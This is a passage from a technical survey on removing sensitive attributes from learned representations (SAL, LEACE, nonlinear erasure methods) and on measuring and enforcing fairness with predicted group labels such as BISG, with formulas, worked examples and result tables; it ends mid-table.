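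Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, replaced the loop with one matrix calculation, which they call spectral attribute removal (SAL):

1. Write Z as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the person's group and 0 elsewhere. Subtract the averages from X and Z so that both are centred on zero.
2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix, where n is the number of people:

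$$\Omega=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i z_i^{\top}.$$

3. Apply a singular value decomposition, Ω = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions in the space of X, ordered by how strongly they vary with Z.
4. Project out the first k of these directions:

$$X' = X-\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_j u_j^{\top}X.$$

One proposed way to choose k is to stop once the next singular value is small enough relative to the largest. This rule does not require measuring disparity. Learning the projection took 0.35 seconds on BERT biographies, compared with 35 minutes for INLP.

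The number of groups limits how many directions SAL can find. If group g has share p_g and average μ_g, and the overall average is μ, then the column of Ω for that group is

$$p_g(\mu_g-\mu).$$

These columns add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the rest. A label with m values therefore gives at most m − 1 directions, however many people are in the data. A two-value gender label gives one direction, the line between the two averages. Crossing the label with Y raises the limit, because each class has its own difference in averages. With two genders and 28 occupations, there are up to 28 such directions, which is one reason the class-by-class version of INLP has more to remove.

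The published SAL results seem to contradict the limit. On word vectors, a linear classifier still predicted gender perfectly after one direction was removed, and its accuracy fell to 50.2% after two were removed. This is probably because the experiments were run without the centring. The columns of Ω are then p_gμ_g, and with two groups these columns are usually independent. The first direction mostly captures the average that both groups share, and the second captures the difference between them. If so, k = 2 in these experiments corresponds to k = 1 in the theory.

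The calculation does not require Z to be a category, so Shao and colleagues could later replace it with a vector computed from profile text.

### What LEACE guarantees

Projecting out the difference in averages may change X more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, that makes the covariance between X and Z zero. Let δ be the difference between two groups' averages and Σ the covariance matrix of X, which must be invertible here. The general formula, which He and colleagues reproduce, then simplifies to

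$$X'=X-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(X-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction is a linear score that averages exactly one unit higher in one group than in the other. LEACE computes this score for each person and shifts X along δ by that amount. The groups then have the same average X, as linear guardedness requires. The averages match exactly in the population or sample whose statistics the formula uses, and approximately for new people.

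If the label is known for each new vector as well as for the training data, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller edit:

$$X'=X-\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z-E[Z]).$$

Here Σ_XZ is the covariance between X and Z, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance of Z. For a categorical label, the edit shifts every member of a group by the same amount, so that the group's average matches the overall average. Having labels when the edit is applied therefore makes it more precise but doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

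### Equal averages, unequal spread

A two-dimensional example shows what all this leaves behind. Take two groups of equal size. In group A, X is (1, −1) or (1, 1) with equal probability. In group B it is (−1, −3) or (−1, 3). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the centred cross-covariance is

$$\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only direction with a nonzero singular value is (1, 0). Projecting it out leaves the second coordinate, which is ±1 in group A and ±3 in group B and averages 0 in both. A logistic regression fitted to this coordinate gives it zero weight and does no better than guessing. A probe that can square the coordinate gets 1 in group A and 9 in group B, so it identifies the group every time. SAL can't remove anything more because the new Ω is zero.

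Even a linear score may be informative if someone uses it in another way. In this example, a cut-off at 2 classifies 75% of people correctly, although ordinary training would not find that cut-off. He and colleagues point out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUC of 0.5 either. If one group always scores 0 and the other scores −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, both average 0, but ranking people from low to high gives an AUC of 0.67.

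Real vectors behave similarly. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a linear classifier predicted gender correctly 49.3% of the time, but a small neural network did so 85.0% of the time. A nonlinear support vector machine with a radial kernel did no better than chance on the same vectors. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger contrast in vectors from a face recognition network. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, while a neural network's accuracy went from 95.8% to 96.0%.

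### Early results on tweets and biographies

Shao and colleagues compared SAL and INLP on the Twitter dialect data and Bias in Bios. For the tweets, they varied how strongly race and sentiment were associated in training. A ratio of 50% means no association, and 80% is the skew in Shen and colleagues' comparison. The test set was again balanced. Each cell shows task accuracy followed by the TPR gap in percentage points.

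| Data | No erasure | INLP | SAL, k = 1 | SAL, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, ratio 50% | 76%, 14 | 76%, 12 | 76%, 14 | 76%, 11 |
| Tweets, ratio 60% | 75%, 22 | 75%, 19 | 75%, 22 | 75%, 9 |
| Tweets, ratio 70% | 74%, 31 | 74%, 26 | 74%, 31 | 74%, 11 |
| Tweets, ratio 80% | 72%, 40 | 52%, 1 | 72%, 36 | 72%, 18 |
| Biographies, FastText word vectors | 75%, 20 | 71%, 9 | 76%, 18 | 76%, 12 |
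| Biographies, BERT | 80%, 21 | 69%, 6 | 78%, 17 | 78%, 9 |

INLP left a gap of one point on the most skewed tweets, but this is not a success because its classifier was right only 52% of the time on a two-way task, and near-random predictions leave little room for a gap between groups. SAL cut the same gap by more than half without losing accuracy. On biographies the choice is less clear, since INLP left smaller gaps but lowered accuracy by 11 points with BERT, compared with 2 for SAL.

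INLP did better on biographies in its original paper, which used more than three times as many. With BERT, the gap fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women dropped from 0.88 to 0.47. With word counts, the gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points and accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%. On the most skewed tweets in the same paper, however, accuracy fell much more, from 84% to 67%, while the gap fell from 45 to 15 points.

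In Shen and colleagues' comparison, INLP shrank the gap on tweets but hardly reduced nonlinear leakage. The gap probably shrank anyway because the task classifier was a single linear layer, which can't easily use the nonlinear traces that INLP leaves. A developer who puts a deeper network on top of the same vectors loses that protection, as Ravfogel and colleagues warn.

### Removing nonlinear traces

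Adversarial training, the older answer to nonlinear leakage, changes the encoder instead of editing finished vectors. Because the adversary can be a neural network, training pushes the encoder to remove nonlinear traces of the attribute too. But the developer needs access to the encoder's weights and normally a task to train on, so the method is awkward for ready-made vectors. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes R-LACE as applying the adversarial setup to finished vectors, where a linear predictor competes against a projection that can remove only a limited number of directions.

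Adversarial training also lacks a guarantee like LEACE's, because the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. In one experiment on faces by Öztürk and colleagues, the training adversary ended with at most 51.8% accuracy on gender, but a new neural network trained on the final vectors reached at least 62.2%.

Newer methods that try to remove nonlinear traces from finished vectors still learn from labels. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. It measures mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages after an implicit mapping to a much larger set of features and is zero only when the distributions are identical. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best version first applies a form of LEACE, which removes m − 1 dimensions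 for a label with m values, and then learns the rest of the projection. Nonlinear erasure avoids the limit on k because it uses the labels to compare more than averages.

Two other methods are common points of comparison:

- KRaM, from Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, pushes apart the vectors of people with similar values of Z while keeping the overall volume of the space roughly constant. It needs only a measure of similarity between values, so Z may be a category, a number or a vector.
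- Obliviator, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduces nonlinear dependence on Z in gradual steps and tracks the loss of useful information along the way. The loss was smaller for vectors from more capable models.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. The encoder turns X into an erased vector, and the decoder reconstructs X from that vector and the person's sensitive attribute, Z. Since the decoder already has Z, the encoder doesn't need to store it, and a penalty discourages any remaining dependence of the vector on Z. Erasure for new people requires no label because it uses only the encoder.

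The table below compares these methods on BERT vectors of biographies. The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who report that always guessing the more common gender is 53.5% accurate. The other rows come from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy of a nonlinear probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
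| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, also given occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Nonlinear erasure now clearly loses less of the other information in a representation than it used to. Simai and colleagues also prove that a representation with perfect reconstruction and perfect independence from Z retains as much information about X as any vector independent of Z can. Their proof assumes that everything in X apart from Z is independent of Z. Biographies violate this assumption because occupation is related to gender, and the researchers acknowledge that no encoder can then remove Z while keeping everything else. They also state that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

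LEOPARD's results on the TPR gap support that warning. Without erasure, a neural-network classifier had a gap of 15.6 points on biographies. With 50 dimensions kept, the gap was still 8.2 points, even though the gender probe was barely better than guessing. With 250 dimensions, the gap was 10.6 points and the classifier predicted occupation with 70.1% accuracy. SAL had reached a gap of 9 points at 78% accuracy, but with a linear classifier and a different sample, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a developer who cares only about the gap may gain little from removing nonlinear traces.

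The results differed on the tweets, where KRaM reduced the gap from 15.0 to 6.6 points while sentiment accuracy only fell from 75.8% to 73.9%. LEOPARD had to discard more of the space and reached 71.8% accuracy with a gap of 6.9 points.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured what linear methods leave behind in newer language models. Using 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, they erased gender from the vectors for biographies, and sycophancy and safety from the vectors for other texts. They allowed accuracy on a control task, such as predicting occupation, to fall by at most 5 percentage points. A neural-network probe still beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 points after LEACE and 13.7 after INLP. Adding a projection that removes the two largest differences in covariance lowered LEACE's figure to 8.9 points. So about half of what LEACE missed was unequal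 spread, as in the two-dimensional example.

Their full method then trains a neural-network probe and moves each vector a small step in a direction that weakens the probe's prediction. To avoid damaging other information, it allows only directions in which similar, unedited vectors vary. It also retrains the probe regularly. The average leakage fell to zero. For gender, the method reduced prediction to chance on 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so on none. The final test used a small neural network, like the probes that guided the erasure, so a different kind of classifier might recover more.

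### How much of the removal comes from the labels

An erasure method that discards dimensions will usually remove some information about Z whichever dimensions it discards. Öztürk and colleagues, who propose the TEMPER method for face vectors, tested this with unusual care by comparing label-based methods with two controls that use no attribute labels. One control keeps the k leading principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and the other keeps k random dimensions. TEMPER starts from the principal components and adjusts them to make a classifier as uncertain as possible about the attribute, while keeping photographs of the same person about as similar as before.

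Leakage here is the accuracy of the best of four kinds of probe on people it has not seen, averaged over groups. Usefulness is the true match rate, the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Multi-IVE is an earlier method that uses gender labels to decide which principal components to drop.

| Method | Gender labels | Dimensions | Worst-case leakage | True match rate |
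|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | no | 512 | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Principal components | no | 128 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Multi-IVE | yes | 128 | 75.2% | 90.2% |
| Principal components | no | 42 | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| TEMPER | yes | 42 | 54.5% | 92.1% |
| Principal components | no | 22 | 58.4% | 82.3% |

Keeping only 42 principal components gives lower leakage and better matching than Multi-IVE, although the labels appear to help Multi-IVE at 128 dimensions, where it leaks much less than the control. The controls also beat nearly all settings of three other methods across most of the leakage range. At 22 dimensions, truncation alone accounts for more than 80% of TEMPER's reduction in leakage.

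Labels matter most when leakage must be kept close to chance. With gender leakage of at most 52.5%, TEMPER keeps a true match rate of 82.4%, compared with 5.1% for principal components and 4.0% for random dimensions. For ethnicity, with four groups and a leakage limit of 27.5%, TEMPER keeps 79.6%, compared with 37.3% for principal components and 31.5% for random dimensions. The ethnicity result is less certain, because probes trained on data closer to the test set found leakage above that limit at every TEMPER setting.

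Gender is hard to erase from face representations because a vector that identifies a person perfectly also determines that person's recorded gender. The size of the trade-off may therefore be different for biographies, but experiments on them still need a control. If leakage falls after a proxy is used to remove many directions, removing the same number of principal components or random directions instead would show whether the proxy contributed anything.

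TEMPER also made false matches almost equally common for men and women in the setting examined for fairness. However, the system then rejected 7.8% of genuine pairs for women and 4.5% for men, compared with 2.3% overall without removal.

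## Predicted groups in place of recorded ones

The methods so far learned from a recorded Z. They can instead use a predicted group, Ẑ, for example one that a classifier infers from a name and an address. The effect of prediction errors depends on who is misclassified as well as how often. A proxy that is wrong for 20% of people can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is, and training against that proxy can widen the true gap.

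### Random errors shrink a gap

Let r₁ and r₀ be the shares of two groups that receive a positive decision, such as a loan. The true gap is r₁ − r₀. Let p₁ be the share of people in predicted group 1 who really belong to it, and p₀ the same for group 0. Suppose also that the decision is independent of the prediction error given Z, so that a woman whom the classifier takes for a man is as likely to get a loan as any other woman. Each predicted group is then a mixture of the two real ones:

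$$P(\hat Y=1\mid\hat Z=1)=p_1r_1+(1-p_1)r_0,\qquad P(\hat Y=1\mid\hat Z=0)=p_0r_0+(1-p_0)r_1.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{measured gap}=(p_1+p_0-1)\,(r_1-r_0).$$

If 80% of the assignments in each predicted group are correct, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap, so a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 6. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) derives the same relationship as a limit on the error, which is at most the true gap times the sum of the two groups' shares of wrong assignments. The error is therefore largest for the most biased models, and a model with no true gap shows none, however poor the proxy is.

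The shares p₁ and p₀ differ from the classifier's accuracy, and p₁ can be much lower when group 1 is small. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the population and the classifier correctly labels 90% of each group. Out of 1,000 people, it puts 90 members of group 1 and 90 members of group 0 into predicted group 1, so p₁ is 50%. With p₀ at about 99%, the measured gap is roughly half the true one.

The formula also works for the TPR gap if everything in it, including p₁ and p₀, refers only to people with Y = 1. The decision must then be independent of the error given both Z and Y. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2023) point out in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* that nobody can test this without data that contains Z and Y together. They also describe a counter-intuitive result by Awasthi and colleagues that, for a fixed number of errors, the measurement is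 best when the errors are split as unequally as possible between the groups. Suppose there are 1,000 people, half in each group, and 200 errors. If the errors are evenly split, the factor is 0.6. If all 200 are members of group 0 placed in group 1, p₁ is 500 out of 700 and p₀ is 100%, so the factor rises to 0.71.

### Errors that follow the outcome

The independence assumption often fails because the proxy and the decision use the same information. Suppose a town has two groups, A and B, with 100 members each. The north has 80 members of A and 20 of B, and the south has 20 of A and 80 of B. A lender looks only at the neighbourhood and approves 70% of applicants from the north and 50% from the south. It approves 66% of group A and 54% of group B, a true gap of 12 points.

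An auditor who assigns everyone in the north to A and everyone in the south to B is right 80% of the time in each predicted group, just as before. But the measured gap is now the full 20-point difference between the neighbourhoods, because the members of A whom the auditor mistakes for B live in the south and are approved at the southern rate. If the auditor relied on the formula and divided by 0.6 to correct for misclassification, the estimate would rise to 33 points.

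Proxy errors can also change which model looks fairer. Zhu and colleagues predicted race from surnames in COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, and found cases where a true gap above 0.10 was measured as 0.02. Random forests also appeared fairer than decision trees under the proxy, when the opposite was true. If the proxy's errors were independent of the models' decisions given true race, using the same proxy on the same data would shrink every model's gap by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. The reversal therefore suggests that the errors were related to the decisions, although chance can also reverse a close comparison.

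### Race from a surname and an address

The standard way to predict race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers developed it to study disparities in health care, and regulators later adopted it for lending cases. It combines two numbers for each race k. The first, nₖ, is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to that race, usually from census tables. The second, aₖ, is the share of all people of that race who live in the person's area. The probability that the person belongs to race k is the product of the two, divided by the sum of these products over all races:

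$$\frac{n_k\,a_k}{\sum_j n_j\,a_j}.$$ Consider a surname whose bearers are 60% White and 40% Black, and ignore other groups. If 0.02% of all White people and 0.1% of all Black people live in the area, the two products are 0.00012 and 0.0004. The probability that the person is Black rises from 40% to 77%. An extension called BIFSG also multiplies by the frequency of the person's first name within each race.

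BISG assumes that surname and area are independent among people of the same race. This is not quite true, partly because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. For fairness audits, the more serious problem is usually that the address also affects the outcome, as in the town above.

### Thresholded and weighted estimates

BISG produces probabilities, and an auditor can turn them into a gap in several ways. A thresholded estimate puts each person into the most likely group, or drops people whose highest probability is below some cut-off. A weighted estimate counts each person partly in both groups. If bᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to group 1, it equals

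$$\frac{\sum_i b_i\hat y_i}{\sum_i b_i}-\frac{\sum_i(1-b_i)\hat y_i}{\sum_i(1-b_i)}.$$

A third option is the slope in a linear regression of the decisions on bᵢ. The table applies all three options to the town. In the first column, the decision depends only on the person's real group, with a gap of 10 points. In the second, the lender looks only at the neighbourhood. Everyone in the north has an 80% probability of belonging to A, and everyone in the south has a 20% probability.

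| Gap in percentage points | Decision depends on group | Decision depends on neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 10 | 12 |
| Thresholded | 6 | 20 |
| Weighted | 3.6 | 12 |
| Regression slope | 10 | 33 |

Weighting gives an exact estimate of the gap when group membership makes no difference beyond the information the proxy already uses. Otherwise, it shrinks the estimated gap even more than thresholding does. On COMPAS, Zhu and colleagues found that weighted estimates of the parity gap were off by 58–67% of its true size, compared with 41–51% for thresholded ones. Thresholded estimates, however, can depend heavily on an arbitrary cut-off.

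The weighted estimate and the slope can also bracket the truth. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, prove that, in large samples with correct probabilities,

$$\text{weighted}=D-\frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y,Z\mid b)]}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)},\qquad \text{slope}=D+\frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y,b\mid Z)]}{\operatorname{Var}(b)},$$

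where D is the true gap. The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same predicted probability, members of group 1 get more positive decisions. The second is positive if, within a real group, people with a higher predicted probability of belonging to group 1 do. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. When both are negative, it still lies between them, but in the opposite order.

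An auditor needs some recorded labels to check the signs. Elzayn and colleagues did this for a model that predicts voter turnout in six US states, with 150,000 people per state, of whom 1,500 had a race label. They compared their ranges with those from a method by Kallus and colleagues, which uses no records that link race to the outcome. Both sets of ranges contained the true gap in every experiment, but those from the Kallus method ran from about −50 to 50 points. The Elzayn ranges were 3.8 times narrower on average and usually showed which group was worse off. On COMPAS, with labels for half of 1,226 people, they were only 1.7 times narrower.

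### A test on insurance premiums

Auditors usually enter predicted race into a regression as if it were a known category. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this practice on 1.85 million North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for that voter's age, gender and ZIP code, assuming a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then used BIFSG to put each voter into the most likely of five groups.

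Of the voters in the predicted Black group, 73.9% had reported being Black, and 86.1% of the predicted White group had reported being White. These figures correspond to p₁ and p₀. Although both are fairly high, BIFSG classified 32% of Black voters as White.

The researchers then separated the two effects. To isolate the shrinking effect, they replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's reported race and compared these averages across the predicted groups. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group pays than White voters.

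| Group | Reported race | Predicted race, shrinking only | Predicted race, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The errors in the confusion matrix explain the $1.71 gap. White voters in the predicted Black group lower its average from $2.66 to about $2.08 above the White level, and members of other groups in the predicted White group raise its average by about $0.37, which leaves a difference of $1.71. With actual premiums, the measured gap doubled to $3.42, 29% more than the true gap. After adjusting for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White gap was still larger with predicted race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

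BIFSG's overcount of Black voters in a ZIP code rose by about 22 for every 100 Black voters the ZIP code had beyond the number implied by the statewide proportion. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but its reported intercepts fit only this direction.) After Xin and colleagues accounted for racial composition and socioeconomic conditions, misclassification was still correlated with the unexplained part of the premiums.

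This dataset resembles the neighbourhood lender case because everyone of the same age and gender in a ZIP code has the same premium, so one would expect an overstated gap. The result may differ where a company makes decisions about individuals. Earlier studies that Xin and colleagues review found overstated gaps in some mortgage data and understated gaps in a study of loan approvals. Xin and colleagues also prove that misclassification must reduce the variation between groups if equal numbers move each way between every pair of groups. They describe the flows between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but 140,072 Black voters were misclassified as White and only 82,036 White voters as Black.

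### Error rates from three proxies

An auditor who knew the proxy's error rates could solve the mixture equations for the true gap. Zhu and colleagues propose to learn those rates without recorded labels, from the agreement between three different proxies. Agreement is evidence of accuracy. If three proxies make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, all three agree on 37% of people, compared with 73% if each is right 90% of the time.

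The method needs three proxies to have as many known quantities as unknowns. With two groups and equally good proxies, the unknowns are the size of group 1 and the two error rates. Three proxies can give each person zero, one, two or three votes for group 1. The shares of people with each number of votes must add up to one, so they supply three known quantities, while two proxies would supply only two.

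The claim that three weak proxies suffice requires each proxy to do better than random guessing, which is easy to satisfy. It also requires the proxies to be independent of each other and have identical error rates given the person's real group, which is much harder. Three classifiers that all use the same name will tend to make the same mistakes, for example about a Black person with a surname more common among White people. Their agreement would then lead the method to overestimate their accuracy and correct too little.

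Zhu and colleagues suggest a chi-squared test on the proxies' predictions as a rough check of independence. But two useful predictors of the same attribute should be associated with each other even if their errors are independent, so without labels this test cannot determine whether the errors are independent.

The COMPAS experiment used three open-source name classifiers with an average accuracy of 69%. The true parity gap was about 0.2. Without correction, the estimates for seven models were off by 41–51% of the true gap. Correcting them with a single set of estimated error rates for everyone reduced the error to 11–31%. Estimating separate error rates for people with positive and negative decisions was less accurate, with errors of 15–45%, even though only this method avoids assuming that decisions are unrelated to proxy errors. On equal opportunity, using separate rates was worse than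 no correction for some models.

The separate version did better on CelebA, a dataset of faces, but the researchers simulated two of the three proxies to fit their requirements. With proxies that were only 58% accurate, it reduced the error in the parity gap from 78% to 20%. The method can improve a poor measurement when independence roughly holds. Weak proxies also reveal less about each person, which helps protect privacy.

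### Training against a predicted group

Since the measured gap is the true gap times a positive factor, closing one closes the other as long as the decision is independent of the proxy's errors both before and after training. Training can break that independence even if it held at the start.

This example again has 100 members in each of groups A and B, and the proxy classifies 80 people in each group correctly. The model initially approves 60% of A and 50% of B, and within each group it approves the same share of the people the proxy classifies correctly as of those it misclassifies. The true gap is therefore 10 points, while the gap measured with the proxy is 6. The table shows three changes, each of which brings the measured gap to zero.

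| Change | Approved in A | Approved in B | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Approve 10 points more of group B, wherever the proxy places them | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Approve 6 points more of everyone in predicted group B | 61.2% | 54.8% | 6.4 points |
| Approve 6 more of the 20 members of A in predicted group B | 66% | 50% | 16 points |

Only the first change keeps the decisions independent of the errors. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted group would produce the second, which helps some people in A, misses some in B, and leaves almost two-thirds of the gap. In the last row, the model meets the proxy's target by approving members of A who are in predicted group B. A learning algorithm can't identify these people, but it searches for the way to satisfy the constraint with the smallest loss of accuracy. If their features make them look better qualified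 than the rest of predicted group B, approving them reduces accuracy least.

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, tested the threshold approach with proxies that were often much cruder than BISG. They took a trained classifier and added a constant to every score in each proxy group. Most experiments aimed for accurate coverage, which means that the classifier accepts a share of each group equal to that group's share of real positives. The error is the average difference between these two shares. For equal opportunity, it is the average difference between each group's TPR and the overall TPR. All errors below are in percentage points and are measured on the true groups in the test data.

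| True groups | Proxy groups | Goal | No correction | Corrected with proxy | Corrected with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium and large businesses | number of photos | coverage | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 500 content providers | 100 size classes | coverage | 16.11 | 13.94 | 6.31 |
| 16 world regions | chain or independent business | coverage | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| Gender in Adult | race | coverage | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
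| Race in Adult | gender | coverage | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Gender in Adult | race | equal opportunity | 6.04 | 5.58 | 0.43 |
| Race in Adult | gender | equal opportunity | 8.66 | 8.53 | 4.71 |

The proxy always helped a little in these comparisons, but usually much less than the true groups. On Adult, gender worked almost as well as race for correcting racial differences in coverage, but it hardly reduced the TPR gap. In another experiment with 24 languages and 35 countries, correcting every group increased the test error even with the true groups, because some groups had too few examples.

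Gupta and colleagues also explain geometrically when a proxy may be useful. They treat each possible setting of a model as a point in space. One region contains the settings that are fair to the true groups, and another contains those that are fair to the proxy groups. If the regions are convex and overlap, and the training loss increases equally in every direction, moving from the unconstrained model to the nearest proxy-fair one does not take it further from the overlap. But a model can get closer to the overlap and still become less fair to the true groups. If the regions do not overlap, fairness and accuracy can both get worse.

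#### Using only confident predictions

*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* examines which predicted attributes a fairness constraint should use. Its method runs the attribute classifier several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. It then trains the task model, with the fairness constraint, only on people whose predicted group is fairly certain. For them, p₁ and p₀ are closer to 100%, so the measured gap is closer to the true one. A weighted variant keeps everyone but gives less influence to people whose predicted group is uncertain.

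The attribute classifier was 85% accurate on Adult and 72% on COMPAS. The table shows task accuracy followed by the equalised-odds gap in percentage points, averaged over seven runs.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 85.1%, 9.1 | 68.1%, 32.5 |
| True labels | 82.9%, 1.7 | 63.4%, 4.1 |
| All predicted labels | 82.9%, 1.9 | 63.4%, 8.0 |
| Only confident predictions | 83.0%, 1.8 | 67.6%, 7.4 |
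| Weighted by confidence | 84.6%, 2.7 | 67.2%, 8.3 |

Replacing true labels with predicted ones made practically no difference on Adult. On COMPAS it doubled the remaining gap, though the gap was still only a quarter of its original size. The paper reports that its method can outperform true labels on most of its datasets. In these two tables, however, the difference on Adult is well within the variation between runs, and on COMPAS the method trades a larger gap for higher accuracy.

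The paper also argues that a model can hardly discriminate by an attribute that is difficult to predict. Among its five datasets, the one with the most uncertain attribute had the smallest parity gap, at 1.4 points. But COMPAS had the largest gap, at 28 points, although its attribute was only the third most certain. Training an unconstrained model only on people with uncertain attributes reduced the parity gap on Adult from 17.1 to 10.6 points but had little effect on COMPAS.

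#### Checking or correcting the proxy during training

A few recorded labels can prevent a model from exploiting the proxy's errors. Elzayn and colleagues require the regression slope to stay below a target during training. They use the labelled people to keep both covariances at the sign required for the slope to remain an upper limit on the true gap as the model changes. They trained turnout models on data from 150,000 people in Florida, 1,500 of whom had race labels. Without constraints, the gaps were 21–29 points. The method's average gap met the target in all 12 experiments, whereas training with a constraint only on the labelled people never met it. Of two other methods for incomplete labels, one met the target once and the other never did.

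Calibrating the proxy is an alternative. Zhu and colleagues trained a smile detector on CelebA, aiming for no parity gap between men and women. Using noisy predicted genders directly left a gap of 5.8 points, compared with 2.1 with true labels. Their calibrated estimates left 1.5–4.5 points, depending on the network that helped simulate the other proxies. Accuracy was 84.7–86.0% with calibration, compared with 84.2% with the raw proxy and 86.5% with true labels.

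*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) instead changes how the proxy is trained. Its algorithm repeatedly searches a chosen class of models for one on which the proxy would give misleading results, and adjusts the proxy to correct this. A developer who later trains a model from that class can use the proxy without seeing the sensitive attribute. Building the proxy still requires recorded labels, and the protection covers only models in that class.

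### Bounds on the true disparity

Without data that links Z to the outcome, an auditor usually cannot determine the true gap, but can sometimes limit how large it might be. Bharti, Yi and Sulam do this for equalised odds. They need to know only how often the proxy is wrong in each direction, and they don't assume independence, although the proxy must be accurate relative to the size of the groups and the model's error rates. If the errors are equally common in both directions, their bound simplifies to

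$$|\text{true TPR gap}|\le|\text{measured TPR gap}|+U\left(\frac{1}{q_1}+\frac{1}{q_0}\right).$$

Here U is the share of the population that the proxy wrongly places in each group, and q₁ and q₀ are the shares of the population that have Y = 1 and are in each predicted group. Suppose the proxy is 96% accurate, so U is 2%, and q₁ and q₀ are both 25%. The last term is then 16 points, so the true TPR gap could be that large even if the measured gap is zero. This would require all of the proxy's errors to fall among people with Y = 1, and the model to accept everyone wrongly placed in one group and reject everyone wrongly placed in the other. This is unlikely, but the data cannot rule it out.

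If the proxy makes more errors in one direction, setting the measured gap to zero no longer gives the best guarantee. In a simulation where all of a 4% error rate went in one direction, this naive correction even raised the bound on the difference in false positive rates above that of the uncorrected model. Bharti, Yi and Sulam therefore aim for a particular nonzero measured gap that minimises the worst case. (Awasthi and colleagues favoured unequal errors because they assumed independence, which excludes the worst case.)

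On CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, a classifier predicted patients' sex with 2.3% error. The method lowered the certified limit on the TPR gap from about 10 points to 6. The naive correction had a smaller true gap but a higher certified limit, and a developer without labels could see only the limit. With true labels, the added term would disappear and the same kind of correction could reduce the true gap to zero.

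Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, derive a similar limit for multicalibration. This standard asks for correct risk scores within each of many overlapping groups, such as White women. Among members of a group with a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be positive. The error for a group is the average difference between score and outcome at each score level, counting people outside the group as zero. Replacing the true group with a predicted one can change this error only through the people whom the proxy places wrongly, and no one's score can differ from the outcome by more than one. This gives

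$$\text{true error}\le\text{measured error}+\min\left(e,\sqrt{\text{MSE}\cdot e}\right),$$

where e is the proxy's error rate for the group and MSE is the model's mean squared error. The second option is smaller when the model predicts outcomes better than the proxy predicts membership.

The developer can reduce the measured part without true labels by repeatedly finding the predicted group and score level with the worst error and shifting those scores. The table shows the resulting limits for decision trees, with the largest proxy error the paper lists for each task.

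| Task | Limit before adjustment | Limit after adjustment | Largest listed proxy error |
|---|---|---|---|
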